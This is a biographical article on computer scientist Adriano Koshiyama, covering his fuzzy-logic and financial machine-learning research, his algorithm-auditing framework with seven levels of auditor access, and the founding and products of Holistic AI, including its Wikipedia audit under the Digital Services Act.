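# Adriano Koshiyama: from machine learning for finance at UCL to co-founding Holistic AI

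## Who is Adriano Koshiyama, and what did he research before AI governance?

Adriano Soares Koshiyama is a Brazilian computer scientist and the co-founder and co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing an organisation's artificial intelligence systems. He is also an honorary research fellow in computer science at University College London (UCL), where he earned his doctorate on machine learning for financial markets.

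In the company's field, an *algorithm audit* is a structured examination of whether an algorithm is legal, ethical and safe. If a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, an auditor might study the data behind it, test whether it treats men and women alike, and ask who in the bank is responsible for its mistakes. The audit can lead to *assurance*, a declaration that the program meets a named standard, practice or rule. A bank with hundreds of such programs could use an *AI governance platform*, which is software for listing an organisation's AI systems, testing them and recording how they meet the rules.

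Koshiyama came to AI governance fairly late. His earlier papers are about systems that learn readable rules from data, and then about trading programs.

### Economics and fuzzy rules in Rio de Janeiro

Koshiyama studied economics at the Federal Rural University of Rio de Janeiro from 2008 to 2011, according to The Org's *Adriano Soares Koshiyama*, an entry in an online directory of company staff. According to the biographical note in his master's dissertation, he worked mainly on applied statistics, economics and beekeeping as an undergraduate, in projects to strengthen producers in the state of Rio de Janeiro. He then took a master's degree in electrical engineering at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), though his subject was computational methods for supporting decisions. Marley Vellasco supervised him, and Ricardo Tanscheit was co-supervisor.

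In his dissertation, *GPFIS*, Koshiyama (2014) built a system that finds its own fuzzy rules. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. For example, a room at 24 degrees might count as "warm" to degree 0.7 and "hot" to degree 0.3. A fuzzy rule joins such statements, as in "if the room is hot and the air is humid, then the fan runs fast". A fuzzy inference system takes in measurements, works out how far each rule applies, combines the conclusions and turns the result into a number or a decision. Engineers first got their rules from plant operators. Such experts are scarce, and in the early 1990s researchers began using algorithms to extract the rules from databases.

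Some of these algorithms imitate natural selection. Genetic programming starts with a population of random candidate solutions, each structured as a tree, and scores them on data. It keeps the better ones and breeds new candidates by swapping branches between trees or changing a branch at random. Koshiyama argued that trees work better for this task than the fixed-length strings traditionally used in genetic algorithms, the more common method, because one problem may need two rules and another twenty. He also objected to evolving whole rules, because a good "if" part can be lost when it happens to be paired with a bad "then" part. GPFIS (Genetic Programming Fuzzy Inference System) therefore evolves only the "if" parts, several per candidate, and a separate procedure gives each one the conclusion that suits it best. The rules may also contain "not" and modifiers such as "very".

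He tried the system on classification, regression, forecasting and control problems, including identifying rock types in a well, balancing an inverted pendulum, and forecasting the exchange rate between the Brazilian real and the dollar. Koshiyama, Escovedo and colleagues (2013), in *GPF-CLASS*, presented an early version for classification at a conference in Cancún, and Koshiyama, Vellasco and Tanscheit (2014), in *GPFIS-CONTROL*, applied the method to control tasks. In the broadest published test, *GPFIS-CLASS*, Koshiyama, Vellasco and Tanscheit (2015) compared it with eight other classifiers on 45 datasets and reported better results on most of them. Six of the eight were also genetic fuzzy systems, so the comparison was mostly with similar methods.

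Another PUC-Rio master's student continued developing the method under the same two supervisors. Ferreira (2015), in *GPFIS-Forecast*, found that for series with little trend, the method's accuracy ranked among the ten best in NN3, a forecasting competition. Series with a strong trend needed preprocessing, which made the resulting rules harder to interpret. That is a drawback for this kind of system, which is attractive because a person can read a rule and disagree with it, something nobody can do with the weights of the neural networks Koshiyama turned to in London.

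### Jobs, internships and the doctorate

He worked in industry between the two degrees and during the second. The Org lists data scientist jobs at SIEVE in 2015, where he developed pricing algorithms for online shops, and at MindX in 2017. It also lists two bank internships, one in derivatives research at Nomura in 2016 and one as a machine learning strategist at Goldman Sachs in 2018. An undated *Speaker profile* by FStech, a financial technology outlet, mentions data science roles in retail, finance, recruitment and research companies.

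Holistic AI's company biography, *Adriano Koshiyama*, describes his time at Goldman Sachs differently. It says he "spent time" in the bank's AI Labs working in research and development, and a shorter version says he worked "in AI Research at Goldman Sachs", with no mention of an internship. Neither the company's account nor the internship one comes from the bank. The two are compatible, but someone who read only the company's would probably imagine a more senior post.

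His time at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is better documented. Holistic AI and The Org both say he was there on its enrichment scheme for doctoral students. In the acknowledgements of an April 2019 paper, he thanks the institute for the facilities where he finished the work, and Brazil's national research council, which paid for his doctoral scholarship.

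One of his supervisors at UCL was Nick Firoozye, a mathematician with a long career in banks and trading firms who also teaches algorithmic trading at the university. Firoozye worked at Nomura from 2009 to 2017, including when Koshiyama interned there. This may explain the internship, though there is no record of a connection.

Sources differ on the date of Koshiyama's doctorate. In *About Me*, Firoozye lists him among his former students with the year 2019. The bibliographic record of Koshiyama's thesis, *Applications of machine learning methods in financial markets* (2020), gives 2020, and The Org also lists 2020 as the year his studies ended. Both dates could be right if he passed the examination in 2019 and received the degree in 2020, but that is a guess.

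The thesis record has no abstract, so his papers from those years are a better guide to his research. In *Algorithms in Future Capital Markets*, a review of the field, Koshiyama, Firoozye and Treleaven (2020) identified deep, adversarial, transfer and meta-learning as the forms of machine learning then disrupting finance. Koshiyama had already written about adversarial learning, and he published a paper on transfer learning later that year.

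### Tuning strategies on artificial price histories

In this research, a trading strategy is a program that uses past prices to determine whether to buy, sell or stay out of each asset, and how much to trade. Before risking money on a strategy, an analyst tests it on old prices, which is called a backtest. The strategy has settings, such as how strongly it reacts to a price move, and the analyst can try thousands of combinations and keep the one that would have earned the most. Many combinations chosen this way did well largely by luck. Their settings fit accidents of the period tested, so the profits do not recur. This problem, called *backtest overfitting*, is serious in finance because each market has only one price history to test on.

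Koshiyama and Firoozye published an article on avoiding the problem in 2019. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Financial Trading Strategies Fine-Tuning and Combination*, Koshiyama, Firoozye and Treleaven (2019) described an "endemic abuse of backtested results" and proposed generating entirely new histories as a remedy. Analysts could already get more out of one history by holding back part of it for checking, or by using the stationary bootstrap, which cuts the real series into short blocks and strings them together in a new order.

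The tool is a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks with opposite aims. The generator G turns random noise z into an artificial daily return. The discriminator D looks at a return and estimates the probability that it is real. In the version used here both also see v, the returns of the preceding 252 trading days, about one year, so that the artificial day has to fit what came before it. Training pursues

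min over G, max over D: E[log D(x | v)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z | v)))]

where x is a real return. D raises the sum by telling real from false, and G lowers it by fooling D. If the contest goes well, the artificial returns become hard to distinguish from the real ones.

Such networks do not reliably improve as they train, so someone has to choose when to stop. The authors saved a copy of the generator every 200 rounds out of 20,000, drew 50 series from each copy, and kept the copy whose series were closest to the real one, measured by root mean square error. This measure is debatable because a generator that ignored its noise and always produced the best single forecast would score well, yet would provide none of the variety that makes artificial histories useful. The authors list other measures as future work. *Fin-GAN* (2024) later changed the training objective too, introducing a loss function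 for the generator based on economic considerations.

To tune a strategy, the procedure uses the generator to produce 100 artificial histories. It fits the strategy with each candidate setting on the earlier part of each history, scores it on the later part, and picks the setting with the best average score. It then trains the strategy with that setting on real data and tests it on the last 1,260 days, about five years, which were held out from every method. Koshiyama and his co-authors tested the procedure on 579 assets, mostly large American and British shares, with some currencies, swaps and indices. They scored the strategies mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by the variability of returns.

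The network mostly failed to beat the older methods. When the strategy was a small neural network, the best of three generators led to a median Sharpe ratio of 0.067, compared with 0.115 for the stationary bootstrap. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the best generator reached 0.150, compared with 0.211 for a form of cross-validation that keeps blocks of consecutive days together. The best generator tied for first place only when the strategy was a simple linear one, at 0.138, and nearly every method scored about the same in that case.

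A second experiment used the artificial histories to train up to 500 versions of a strategy and averaged their predictions. With regression trees, the largest generator had a median of 0.098, compared with 0.074 for the bootstrap. With neural networks, the generator had a median of 0.085, compared with 0.092 for the bootstrap. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Koshiyama and colleagues report all this openly and conclude modestly that the method is a viable addition to the toolkit, especially where others fail. Their evidence that it helps where others fail is weak. They cite examples such as the S&P 500 index, on which trees trained on artificial histories reached a Sharpe ratio of about 1 while the bootstrap ended near zero, and list five assets on which their largest generator beat all nine alternatives. But with ten methods and 579 assets, every method will come first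 somewhere by chance, and picking out the winners afterwards is a mild case of the habit the paper was meant to correct. To support the claim, they would need a way to tell in advance which assets the generator will do best on. The returns also exclude trading costs, since they calculate a strategy's return as the asset's return times the position. The journal *Quantitative Finance* published the final version by Koshiyama, Firoozye and Treleaven in 2021.

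### QuantNet

The next paper, *QuantNet* (Koshiyama, Blumberg and colleagues, 2020), took a different approach to the shortage of data. A single stock market provides only a few thousand days of prices, which a neural network can easily memorise. Because markets influence one another, *QuantNet* uses a network that learns from 58 of them at once. This is called *transfer learning*, which means using what a model learned on one task or market to improve its performance on another.

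In QuantNet, each market has its own encoder and decoder. Both are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry a memory from one day to the next. The encoder takes the day's returns and condenses them, together with its memory, into a short list of numbers e. Every market then passes its e through the same layer, z = Ze + b. The decoder takes z, updates its own memory d and sets a position for each share, s = tanh(Wd + c), which lies between −1 (a full unit sold short) and 1 (a full unit bought). Z and b are the only weights that all markets share, so what the model learns from Korean shares can affect its trading in Brazil only through them.

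QuantNet trains to maximize the Sharpe ratio, whereas most forecasting models train to minimize prediction error. For each share, the program computes ρ = (μ/σ) × √252, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the strategy's daily returns over the training window and 252 is the number of trading days in a year. It averages ρ over the shares in each market and then over markets, so Lithuania with five shares counts as much as the American small-company index with 554. The researchers chose this measure because a forecast with a small error can still lose money. In the earlier paper, two methods had nearly equal errors on the S&P 500 but very different Sharpe ratios.

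Koshiyama and colleagues used daily prices of 3,103 shares, for most markets from around 2010 to March 2019, to compare QuantNet with four standard strategies and two models that learn each market separately. The results cover the last 752 trading days, about three years. The table gives medians across all the shares. The Calmar ratio divides the average return by the worst fall from a peak.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Calmar ratio |
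|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Risk parity (smaller positions in more volatile shares) | 0.156 | 0.096 |
| Time series momentum (buy what has risen, sell what has fallen) | 0.226 | 0.140 |
| Cross-sectional momentum (buy the best performers, sell the worst) | 0.235 | 0.143 |
| LSTM, no transfer | 0.304 | 0.159 |
| Linear model, no transfer | 0.307 | 0.169 |
| QuantNet | 0.355 | 0.241 |

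The abstract first reports a Sharpe ratio 51% higher than that of the best standard strategy (0.355 against 0.235). Most of that gain comes from machine learning within single markets. A plain linear model trained on each market alone reaches 0.307, which accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.12 improvement. Sharing between markets, the paper's own contribution, adds the remaining 0.05, a gain of roughly 15% over the linear model. It also raised the number of shares with a Sharpe ratio above 1 from 432 to 583. The paper reports that the difference is significant at the 1% level, but its test treats each share as independent evidence, and shares in the same market tend to rise and fall together.

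The gain varied by market. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.06 to 0.78 among S&P 500 shares and from 0.13 to 1.36 in Saudi Arabia, but in Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa the model without transfer did better. Markets with only six or seven years of training data gained a lot, as expected if transfer makes up for missing data, while those with about ten years did not benefit. There is some evidence that the shared layer captures real similarities between markets. Although the network received no geographic information, when Koshiyama and his co-authors grouped the markets by their encoders' output, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and France fell together, as did most of the developed Asian markets.

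The reliability of the 0.355 figure depends on how the authors chose the winning design, which the paper does not make clear. The main text describes a training set and a validation set, and reports results on the validation set under the best settings. Researchers normally use validation data to choose settings, and a score on the same data can overstate how well the model performs. In an appendix, the authors describe the validation data, which cover the last 752 days, as a holdout set to which they applied the settings after choosing them. They do not identify a third set that they could have used to make that choice.

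The appendix also compares sixteen designs of QuantNet, with different layer types and sizes. Their median Sharpe ratios run from 0.189 to 0.355, and the headline figure is the highest. Ten of them did worse than the linear model without transfer. The result stands as reported if Koshiyama and his co-authors chose their design before they saw these numbers, but if they picked it from the table, part of the 0.05 gain is luck from backtest overfitting. Either way, the benefit of transfer depends heavily on the design, and a trader starting afresh could not count on it.

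Trading costs are missing here too, both from the training objective and from the reported results, although QuantNet can change its position in every share every day. Quantpedia, in *The Expected Returns of Machine-Learning Strategies*, quotes a study of nine other such strategies in which costs cut average returns by 13% to 40%. With volatility unchanged, a cut of that size would lower QuantNet's 0.355 to between 0.31 and 0.21. Its rivals would have trading costs as well, but the momentum strategies would probably pay less because they act on a slow-moving average over the past year, so QuantNet's lead over them could shrink a good deal. Whether its advantage over the models without transfer would survive depends on how often each of them trades, and the paper has no figures on that. The journal version of *QuantNet* appeared in *Quantitative Finance* in 2022.

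The 2020 paper ends with a short statement on its broader impact. Koshiyama and colleagues write that trading systems may become "more opaque, and increase systemic risk" as they grow more complex, and that giving individuals good systems could open up trading to more people. They thought QuantNet itself was unlikely to have much of either effect, partly because it offered no interface for making financial decisions.

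## What did he and his colleagues propose for auditing algorithms?

Around the end of his doctorate, Koshiyama turned from trading programs to algorithm audits. In January 2021, Koshiyama, Emre Kazim and 18 colleagues proposed a framework for these audits in a preprint, *Towards Algorithm Auditing*. Kazim is a philosopher who co-founded Holistic AI with Koshiyama. He told Elliot Leavy in an interview in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing* that Koshiyama, as lead author, had put the framework together.

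Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022) published an eleven-page version, *Algorithm Auditing*, in the IEEE magazine *Computer*. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024) then published the full article, *Towards algorithm auditing*, in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*. Its 22 authors included academics and people from Cisco, Unilever, the London Stock Exchange, the British tax authority and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. One of the two authors who joined after the preprint was Siddhant Chatterjee, a policy strategist at Holistic AI according to his OECD profile. Some authors therefore had a commercial interest in the industry they described.

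The abstract of the first version of *Towards Algorithm Auditing* began with Volkswagen's emissions fraud and a software glitch that cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $450 million. The glitch was a natural example for Koshiyama, who had just spent years on trading systems. The 2024 version replaced these with Google's photo software, which labelled a Black couple as gorillas, and Microsoft's abusive chatbot Tay. Both versions include Amazon's recruiting tool, which the company scrapped after finding that it was biased against women.

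### Activities, stages and risks

Koshiyama and colleagues divide algorithm auditing into four activities. *Development* is building the system and documenting how it was built, *assessment* is evaluating what it does, *mitigation* is fixing or improving it, and *assurance* is the final declaration that it meets a standard. Including development is useful because many problems are easier to find in the records of how a team built a system than in the system itself, although auditors normally arrive after the work is finished.

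They then break development into five stages. Take a tool that ranks job applicants:

1. In *data and task setup*, the developers collect past applications and decide what the tool should predict.
2. In *feature pre-processing*, they turn each application into variables, such as years of experience.
3. In *model selection*, they train several models and compare them.
4. In *post-processing and reporting*, they set the score an applicant needs and present the results to the people who will use the tool.
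5. In *productionizing and deploying*, they put it to work and monitor it.

At every stage the auditor looks for four kinds of risk. *Explainability* concerns whether users and developers can understand the tool's decisions, and *robustness* whether it is accurate, safe and hard to tamper with. *Fairness* concerns unfair treatment of people or organisations, and *privacy* leaks of personal or critical data. With five stages, that makes twenty combinations of stage and risk to check. For fairness, the auditor of the hiring tool would check at the first stage whether the past applications include enough women, and at the last whether anyone measures bias while the tool is running. For privacy, the auditor would look for a data protection impact assessment at the first stage and limits on how many queries a user can send at the last.

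The four risks interact, so a fix for one can worsen another. Koshiyama and his colleagues illustrate this with a chart of possible configurations of one algorithm. Only three configurations pass when they require the difference in selection rates between groups to stay within 0.1 either way and accuracy to be at least 0.53. In another example, dropping every variable with an importance below 0.025 leaves 8 of the original 20. The smaller model needs less personal data and is easier to explain, though they warn that it could also be easier to reverse-engineer.

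A third example, a program for processing mortgage applications, shows why removing a sensitive variable is not enough to prevent bias. The program never received the applicant's sex, yet income and loan amount affected its decisions much more for women than for men. Other variables can act as proxies for the missing one, just as an applicant's neighbourhood can be a proxy for race.

How developers mitigate a problem the auditor has found depends on the stage at which they intervene. They could give some past applicants more weight in the training data, add a fairness constraint to the training itself, or adjust the model's decisions afterwards. Each of these fixes changes the system, so it needs a new assessment. Assurance comes last and covers only the standard the auditor applied. Koshiyama and colleagues note that a system can pass the audit and still break a law the audit didn't cover.

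### Seven levels of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the company will show. Researchers usually distinguish a "black box", which they can only query, from a "white box", which they can inspect fully. Koshiyama and colleagues divide this scale into seven levels of access. Each level gives the auditor more information than the one before, which allows more detailed findings.

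| Level | What the auditor has | What this allows on fairness | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and checklists, but no contact with the model | Checklist | Sales forecasting |
| 2. Model | Can send in artificial inputs and see the outputs | Adversarial tests | Cybersecurity |
| 3. Input | The input data behind the model, and its outputs for them | Compare selection rates | Recruitment |
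| 4. Outcome | The true outcomes for the same data | Compare error rates | Credit scoring |
| 5. Parameters | Can change the model's parameters | See whether bias measures are stable | Facial recognition |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective the model was trained on | Weigh bias against the model's loss | Algorithmic trading |
| 7. White box | Everything, including the type of model | Examine how developers chose and built it | Self-driving vehicles |

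Koshiyama and his colleagues suggest that regulators could use the scale to balance risk against trade secrets. Low-risk systems might need only a checklist, while riskier ones would need to be more open. In its entry on a British government website, Holistic AI says that the level of access could limit how deep its own audits go, though its auditors try to extract as much information as possible.

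Level 7, the top of the scale, involves so much confidential material that Koshiyama and colleagues consider it best suited to internal auditors or in-house consultants. Self-driving vehicles, their example for this level, would then get the most thorough audit, but the people doing it would be the least independent. A regulator could avoid this by giving outside auditors full access under a duty of confidentiality. Koshiyama and colleagues mention non-disclosure agreements, but mainly as a reason to keep such audits in-house.

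### An invented example: the hiring tool

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for questions of discrimination. In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool screens 100 men and 100 women and selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women.

At level 3 the auditor has the applications and can see whom the tool selects. If the records also show each applicant's sex, the auditor can compare selection rates, which are 40% and 28%. Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, list six measures of bias, and four of them need nothing more:

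- *Disparate impact* is the women's rate divided by the men's, 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.
- *Statistical parity* compares the two rates directly. The difference is 0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12, just outside the limit of 0.1 in the chart described above.
- *Cohen's d* divides that difference by the pooled standard deviation, here about 0.47, which gives −0.26. This is usually considered a small effect.
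- The *2-SD rule* treats a gap as unfair if it is more than two standard deviations from what one would expect without bias. Here it is about 1.8, so the tool passes.

The tool fails on the first measure and passes on the last because the ratio measures the size of the gap, while the 2-SD rule tests whether chance could explain it. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be about 5.7 standard deviations and the tool would fail both tests. An auditor who could choose the measure after seeing the data could often determine whether the tool passes.

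None of the four shows whether the tool made mistakes. The auditor needs level 4 to find that out, because it adds the true outcomes, which in this case are whether each applicant was suitable for the job. The table gives two possibilities for the women, both consistent with everything the auditor saw at level 3.

| | Men | Women, case A | Women, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 30 | 50 |
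| Suitable and selected | 35 | 21 | 23 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Total selected | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| True positive rate (share of suitable applicants selected) | 70% | 70% | 46% |
| False positive rate (share of unsuitable applicants selected) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last two measures in the recruitment paper use these rates. The *equal opportunity difference* is the women's true positive rate minus the men's. It is zero in case A and −0.24 in case B. The *average odds difference* takes the mean of the gaps in both rates:

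AOD = ½ [(FPR women − FPR men) + (TPR women − TPR men)]

This is zero in case A and ½ (0 − 0.24) = −0.12 in case B. In case A the tool treats suitable men and women alike, and the gap in selection comes from the applicant pool. In case B it rejects suitable women much more often than suitable men, which is a serious problem for the company.

Koshiyama and colleagues note in passing that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness, and Case A shows why. Suppose the company wanted to select 40 women as well as 40 men. Only 30 women are suitable, so it would have to accept at least ten of the 70 unsuitable women. The selection rates would then be equal, but the false positive rate would be at least 14% for women, compared with 10% for men.

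Level 4 is reliable only if its "true" outcomes are, and in hiring these are doubtful because a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. Kazim and colleagues suggest checking the tool against another model or against manual screening, but if the human screeners underrated women, a biased tool that copied them would appear accurate. Case B could then look like case A. Koshiyama and his co-authors list historical bias in data among the causes of unfair systems, but they do not warn that it can also make this test unreliable.

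The example also shows a mistake in the 2024 article. Koshiyama and colleagues place New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, at level 4 because the audits measure differences in outcomes between groups. Their own table puts such comparisons at level 3. "Outcome" seems to mean both the tool's decision and what was actually true of the applicant. This matters to anyone relying on the law because an audit of selection rates alone cannot distinguish case A from case B. Koshiyama and colleagues place the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, at level 1 because its auditors assess the platforms' processes for reducing risk.

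### Applying the framework to recruitment

Kazim was the first author and Koshiyama the second author of the recruitment paper, which appeared in September 2021. It applies the preprint's framework to software that reads CVs, scores video interviews or estimates personality from games. The authors did not audit any of these products, so the paper explains what an auditor should examine but has no evidence on how well the approach works.

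It proposes that the auditor check the data for protected characteristics and for variables that could reveal them. Amazon's tool, for example, penalised CVs containing the word "women's". The auditor also checks the model for overfitting, which could make the tool unreliable for applicants unlike those it was trained on. Finally, the auditor uses the development records to find out why the team chose certain variables and whether it tested for differences between groups.

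Kazim and colleagues also assess risk by how the employer uses the tool. They consider risk lower when a person can intervene, and higher when the tool relies on contentious evidence such as facial expressions. They think a simple filter at the start of the process is probably low-risk, while a tool that picks candidates for the final interview needs closer inspection. This is questionable because an early filter affects the most applicants and may reject them before anyone has read their applications, which makes it high-risk by the paper's own standard of human control.

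The two papers differ on how much access a recruitment audit needs. In 2021 Kazim and colleagues recommended a high level of access because hiring is a high-risk use, but the 2024 table lists recruitment as the typical case for level 3, below credit scoring. The worked example supports the earlier recommendation.

Kazim and colleagues chose the framework because they found that others gave little technical detail. They thought some explained how to fit audits into a company's routines without specifying which properties of the system to test, and others were too removed from engineering practice. The 2024 article provides much of this detail, including formulas for accuracy, bias and resistance to attack, and named methods for each risk. For privacy, for example, it names federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy, which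 adds noise to hide any one person's contribution.

An auditor would still have to make the hardest decisions with little guidance. The article lists two main definitions of group fairness and leaves the choice between them to each case. Its limit of 0.1 on bias is an illustration, and it gives no threshold at which a real system should fail. It leaves for future research which risks to put first, how much access a given system requires, and whether the body that issues a certificate should be separate from the auditor. The framework shows an engineer what to measure, but a company that wanted to pass could still choose a lenient measure and a generous limit.

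### Who did the early research?

Holistic AI's description of Koshiyama as "responsible for the early research on AI auditing, assurance, and risk management" is broader than the record supports.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed "algorithm audits" more than six years before the preprint. They took the idea from housing research in the 1970s, when economists at the US housing department developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination. In the best-known kind, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues wanted to do something similar to online platforms, and described five designs:

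- In a *code audit*, researchers obtain the algorithm itself.
- In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask users what they saw, or collect their search results.
- In a *scraping audit*, they send a platform repeated queries and record the results.
- In a *sock puppet audit*, programs pose as users of different kinds.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, they pay people or recruit volunteers to do the same.

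They preferred the last, partly because American computer crime law might prohibit scraping and sock puppets. They doubted that reading code would achieve much, since harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm runs on particular data.

Others were also working on algorithm auditing in the same years. Teaching slides by Penn HCI, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, date AI auditing from around 2010. They cite Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. By February 2021, a month after the preprint, there were enough audits for a systematic review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, which discusses an earlier survey of methods by Sandvig and colleagues.

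These were mostly audits by outsiders, whereas Koshiyama had in mind something closer to a financial audit, in which the company cooperates. He was not the first to propose this either. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) presented a complete framework for internal algorithm audits, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, at a conference in Barcelona in January 2020, a year before his preprint. Assurance is older still, and the 2024 article cites a 1988 report for NASA on assuring the quality of AI software.

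In 2019 Koshiyama co-wrote an article on algorithms and the law, and gave a talk at UCL on assessing the impact of algorithms. The talk's title included fairness, robustness and explainability, three of the four risks in the later framework. He was arguably an early contributor to technical audits carried out with a company's consent, and the seven levels of access are a useful part of that work. But someone who read only the 2024 article could easily think the field is newer than it is. The article calls auditing a "novel area of research and practice", and its 128 references include neither Sandvig and colleagues nor Raji and colleagues. Kazim and Koshiyama knew of the work by Raji and colleagues, since they cited it in the recruitment paper.

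Omitting Sandvig also leaves a gap in the framework. Koshiyama's scale begins with what a company agrees to disclose, but Sandvig and colleagues expected that companies with something to hide would resist. Their sock puppets have roughly level 2 access without anyone's permission. An outsider could send the hypothetical hiring tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, and find evidence of discrimination that its owner would not have volunteered.

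### Language models

The 2024 article was published well after ChatGPT's release, but its framework is built around models whose predictions can be compared with a right answer. A language model writes open-ended text, often with no single correct answer, so the error rates of level 4 are hard to define. The order of the levels is also a problem, because on Koshiyama's scale an auditor sees the training data before gaining control of the parameters. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight language model, but the developer usually keeps the training data secret, so an auditor has part of level 5 without level 3.

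Koshiyama's recent research is largely about these models. The computer science bibliography dblp lists at least four preprints from September 2025 that he co-wrote. Two of them, both titled *Mind the Gap*, concern red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. The second compares attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with attacks on an agent, a system in which the model can take actions. An auditor who tested only the model could miss weaknesses that arise when it acts. Another preprint, *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, is about how models trained repeatedly on synthetic text can remain fluent while getting facts wrong.

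Koshiyama and his colleagues have continued to study bias. *SAGED*, a paper on a system for building bias tests for language models, appeared at the COLING conference in 2025, with Koshiyama, Kazim and their frequent collaborator Zekun Wu among its authors, according to dblp. The same year he co-wrote *HyPA-RAG*, on a system that retrieves documents to help a language model answer questions about AI law and policy. It appeared in the industry track of NAACL, another leading conference on language processing.

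## How did Holistic AI begin, and what does he lead today?

Koshiyama was a doctoral student working on trading programs when he met Kazim at UCL in 2018. The date comes from *Emre Kazim*, a profile on the website of International Curators Forum, an arts organisation. Kazim had studied chemistry before taking a doctorate in philosophy. According to his Holistic AI biography, also titled *Emre Kazim*, he worked in UCL's computer science department on an interdisciplinary response to the ethics of AI, and met Koshiyama through that work.

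The hiring tool example above shows why they might have needed each other. A computer scientist can calculate all six measures of bias, but deciding which ones a fair employer should meet is a question of ethics and law.

Holistic AI Limited was incorporated on 20 October 2020, according to the British company register. Its entry, Companies House's *Company Overview for HOLISTIC AI LIMITED (12962678)*, lists its business as IT consultancy and other IT services. When the auditing preprint came out three months later, Koshiyama and Kazim already had a company that could sell such audits.

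### From audits to software

In an early profile, FStech introduced Holistic AI as "an Algorithm Auditing and Assurance company". In a later profile of Koshiyama, FF News presents it as software for governance, risk and compliance, and in his current biography the company calls its product an "AI Governance Platform for the enterprise". The profiles are undated, but the number of papers they credit to him rises from 30 to 50 to 70, which gives their order. The analyst firm Bloor Research seems to have described the company partway through this change, since its entry, *Holistic AI*, lists both a register of AI risks and consulting.

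The auditing framework calls for a new assessment after every fix, which may explain the shift. At a large company, an auditor who visits once a year can't keep up, whereas software can repeat the same checks every day. Software is also easier to sell to many customers at once. In its account of its origins, Holistic AI says the founders wanted a "scalable" solution.

Holistic AI still does audits. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a September list of ethical AI platforms, includes audits among the company's products. According to a December 2024 press release, the company also uses what its policy and legal staff learn from audits to improve the software.

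If an insurer with offices in several countries buys the platform, the software connects to its data and AI systems and looks for AI projects, including *shadow AI*, the tools that staff use without approval. Holistic AI considers this search urgent because business teams can now build their own AI agents without writing code. The software lists each project in an inventory, then assesses its technical and legal risks, which depend on what the insurer uses it for and where. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may need a bias audit if the insurer hires in New York, but one that sorts invoices does not.

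The platform then tests the system, including by red teaming, and suggests ways to reduce the risks. Once the system is in use, the platform monitors it and reports to executives on a dashboard. By June 2026 the company was also advertising "runtime enforcement", which means applying rules to a system while it runs. For the insurer, that might mean stopping a chatbot from revealing a customer's medical records.

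Unilever, the consumer goods company, is the customer whose use of the platform is easiest to follow. According to a Holistic AI brochure hosted by Microsoft, Unilever lacked an overview of its AI systems and knew that written policies would not be enough. Its staff now log their uses of AI and submit new projects on the platform, which helps assess both Unilever's own systems and those it buys. The brochure quotes an article in *MIT Sloan Management Review* that described the platform as "the place to start the review process" for people leading AI projects at Unilever. The two companies are also connected through research, as Unilever staff helped write the 2024 auditing article.

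These accounts explain what the software is supposed to do, but they don't measure how well it works. The most useful figure would be the share of a customer's AI systems that the search misses, because a system missing from the inventory is never tested.

### The audit of Wikipedia

Holistic AI's best-documented work for a client is its 2024 audit of Wikipedia under the European Union's Digital Services Act, carried out for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site. The Act places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains that these platforms must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply, and that 19 providers published their first reports at the end of 2024.

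Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Holistic AI, then four years old, did one of the other two. That is a better sign of its standing than the phrase "world's first independent audit of Wikipedia" in its case study, *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*. Every platform was having its first audit under the Act that year.

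The auditors looked at how Wikipedia handles complaints, reports on its moderation, and assesses and reduces risks. They also spoke to some volunteers who write and moderate the encyclopedia. Kazim said the company learned from the work how the law applies to a large platform without advertisements, a marketplace or ratings.

The main fault they found was in the terms of use. Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, summarised the audit for *The Signpost*, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors. The law requires terms of use in the official languages of the EU's member states, and Wikipedia fell short for eight countries, including Italy, Poland and Greece. The auditors classed this as "non-material" non-compliance. They made three recommendations:

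- The Foundation should control the translations itself, because volunteers' versions could change the meaning by accident.
- It should put emergency and regulatory contact details directly in the terms instead of on separate linked pages.
- It should write separate terms for the EU that do not refer to laws from elsewhere.

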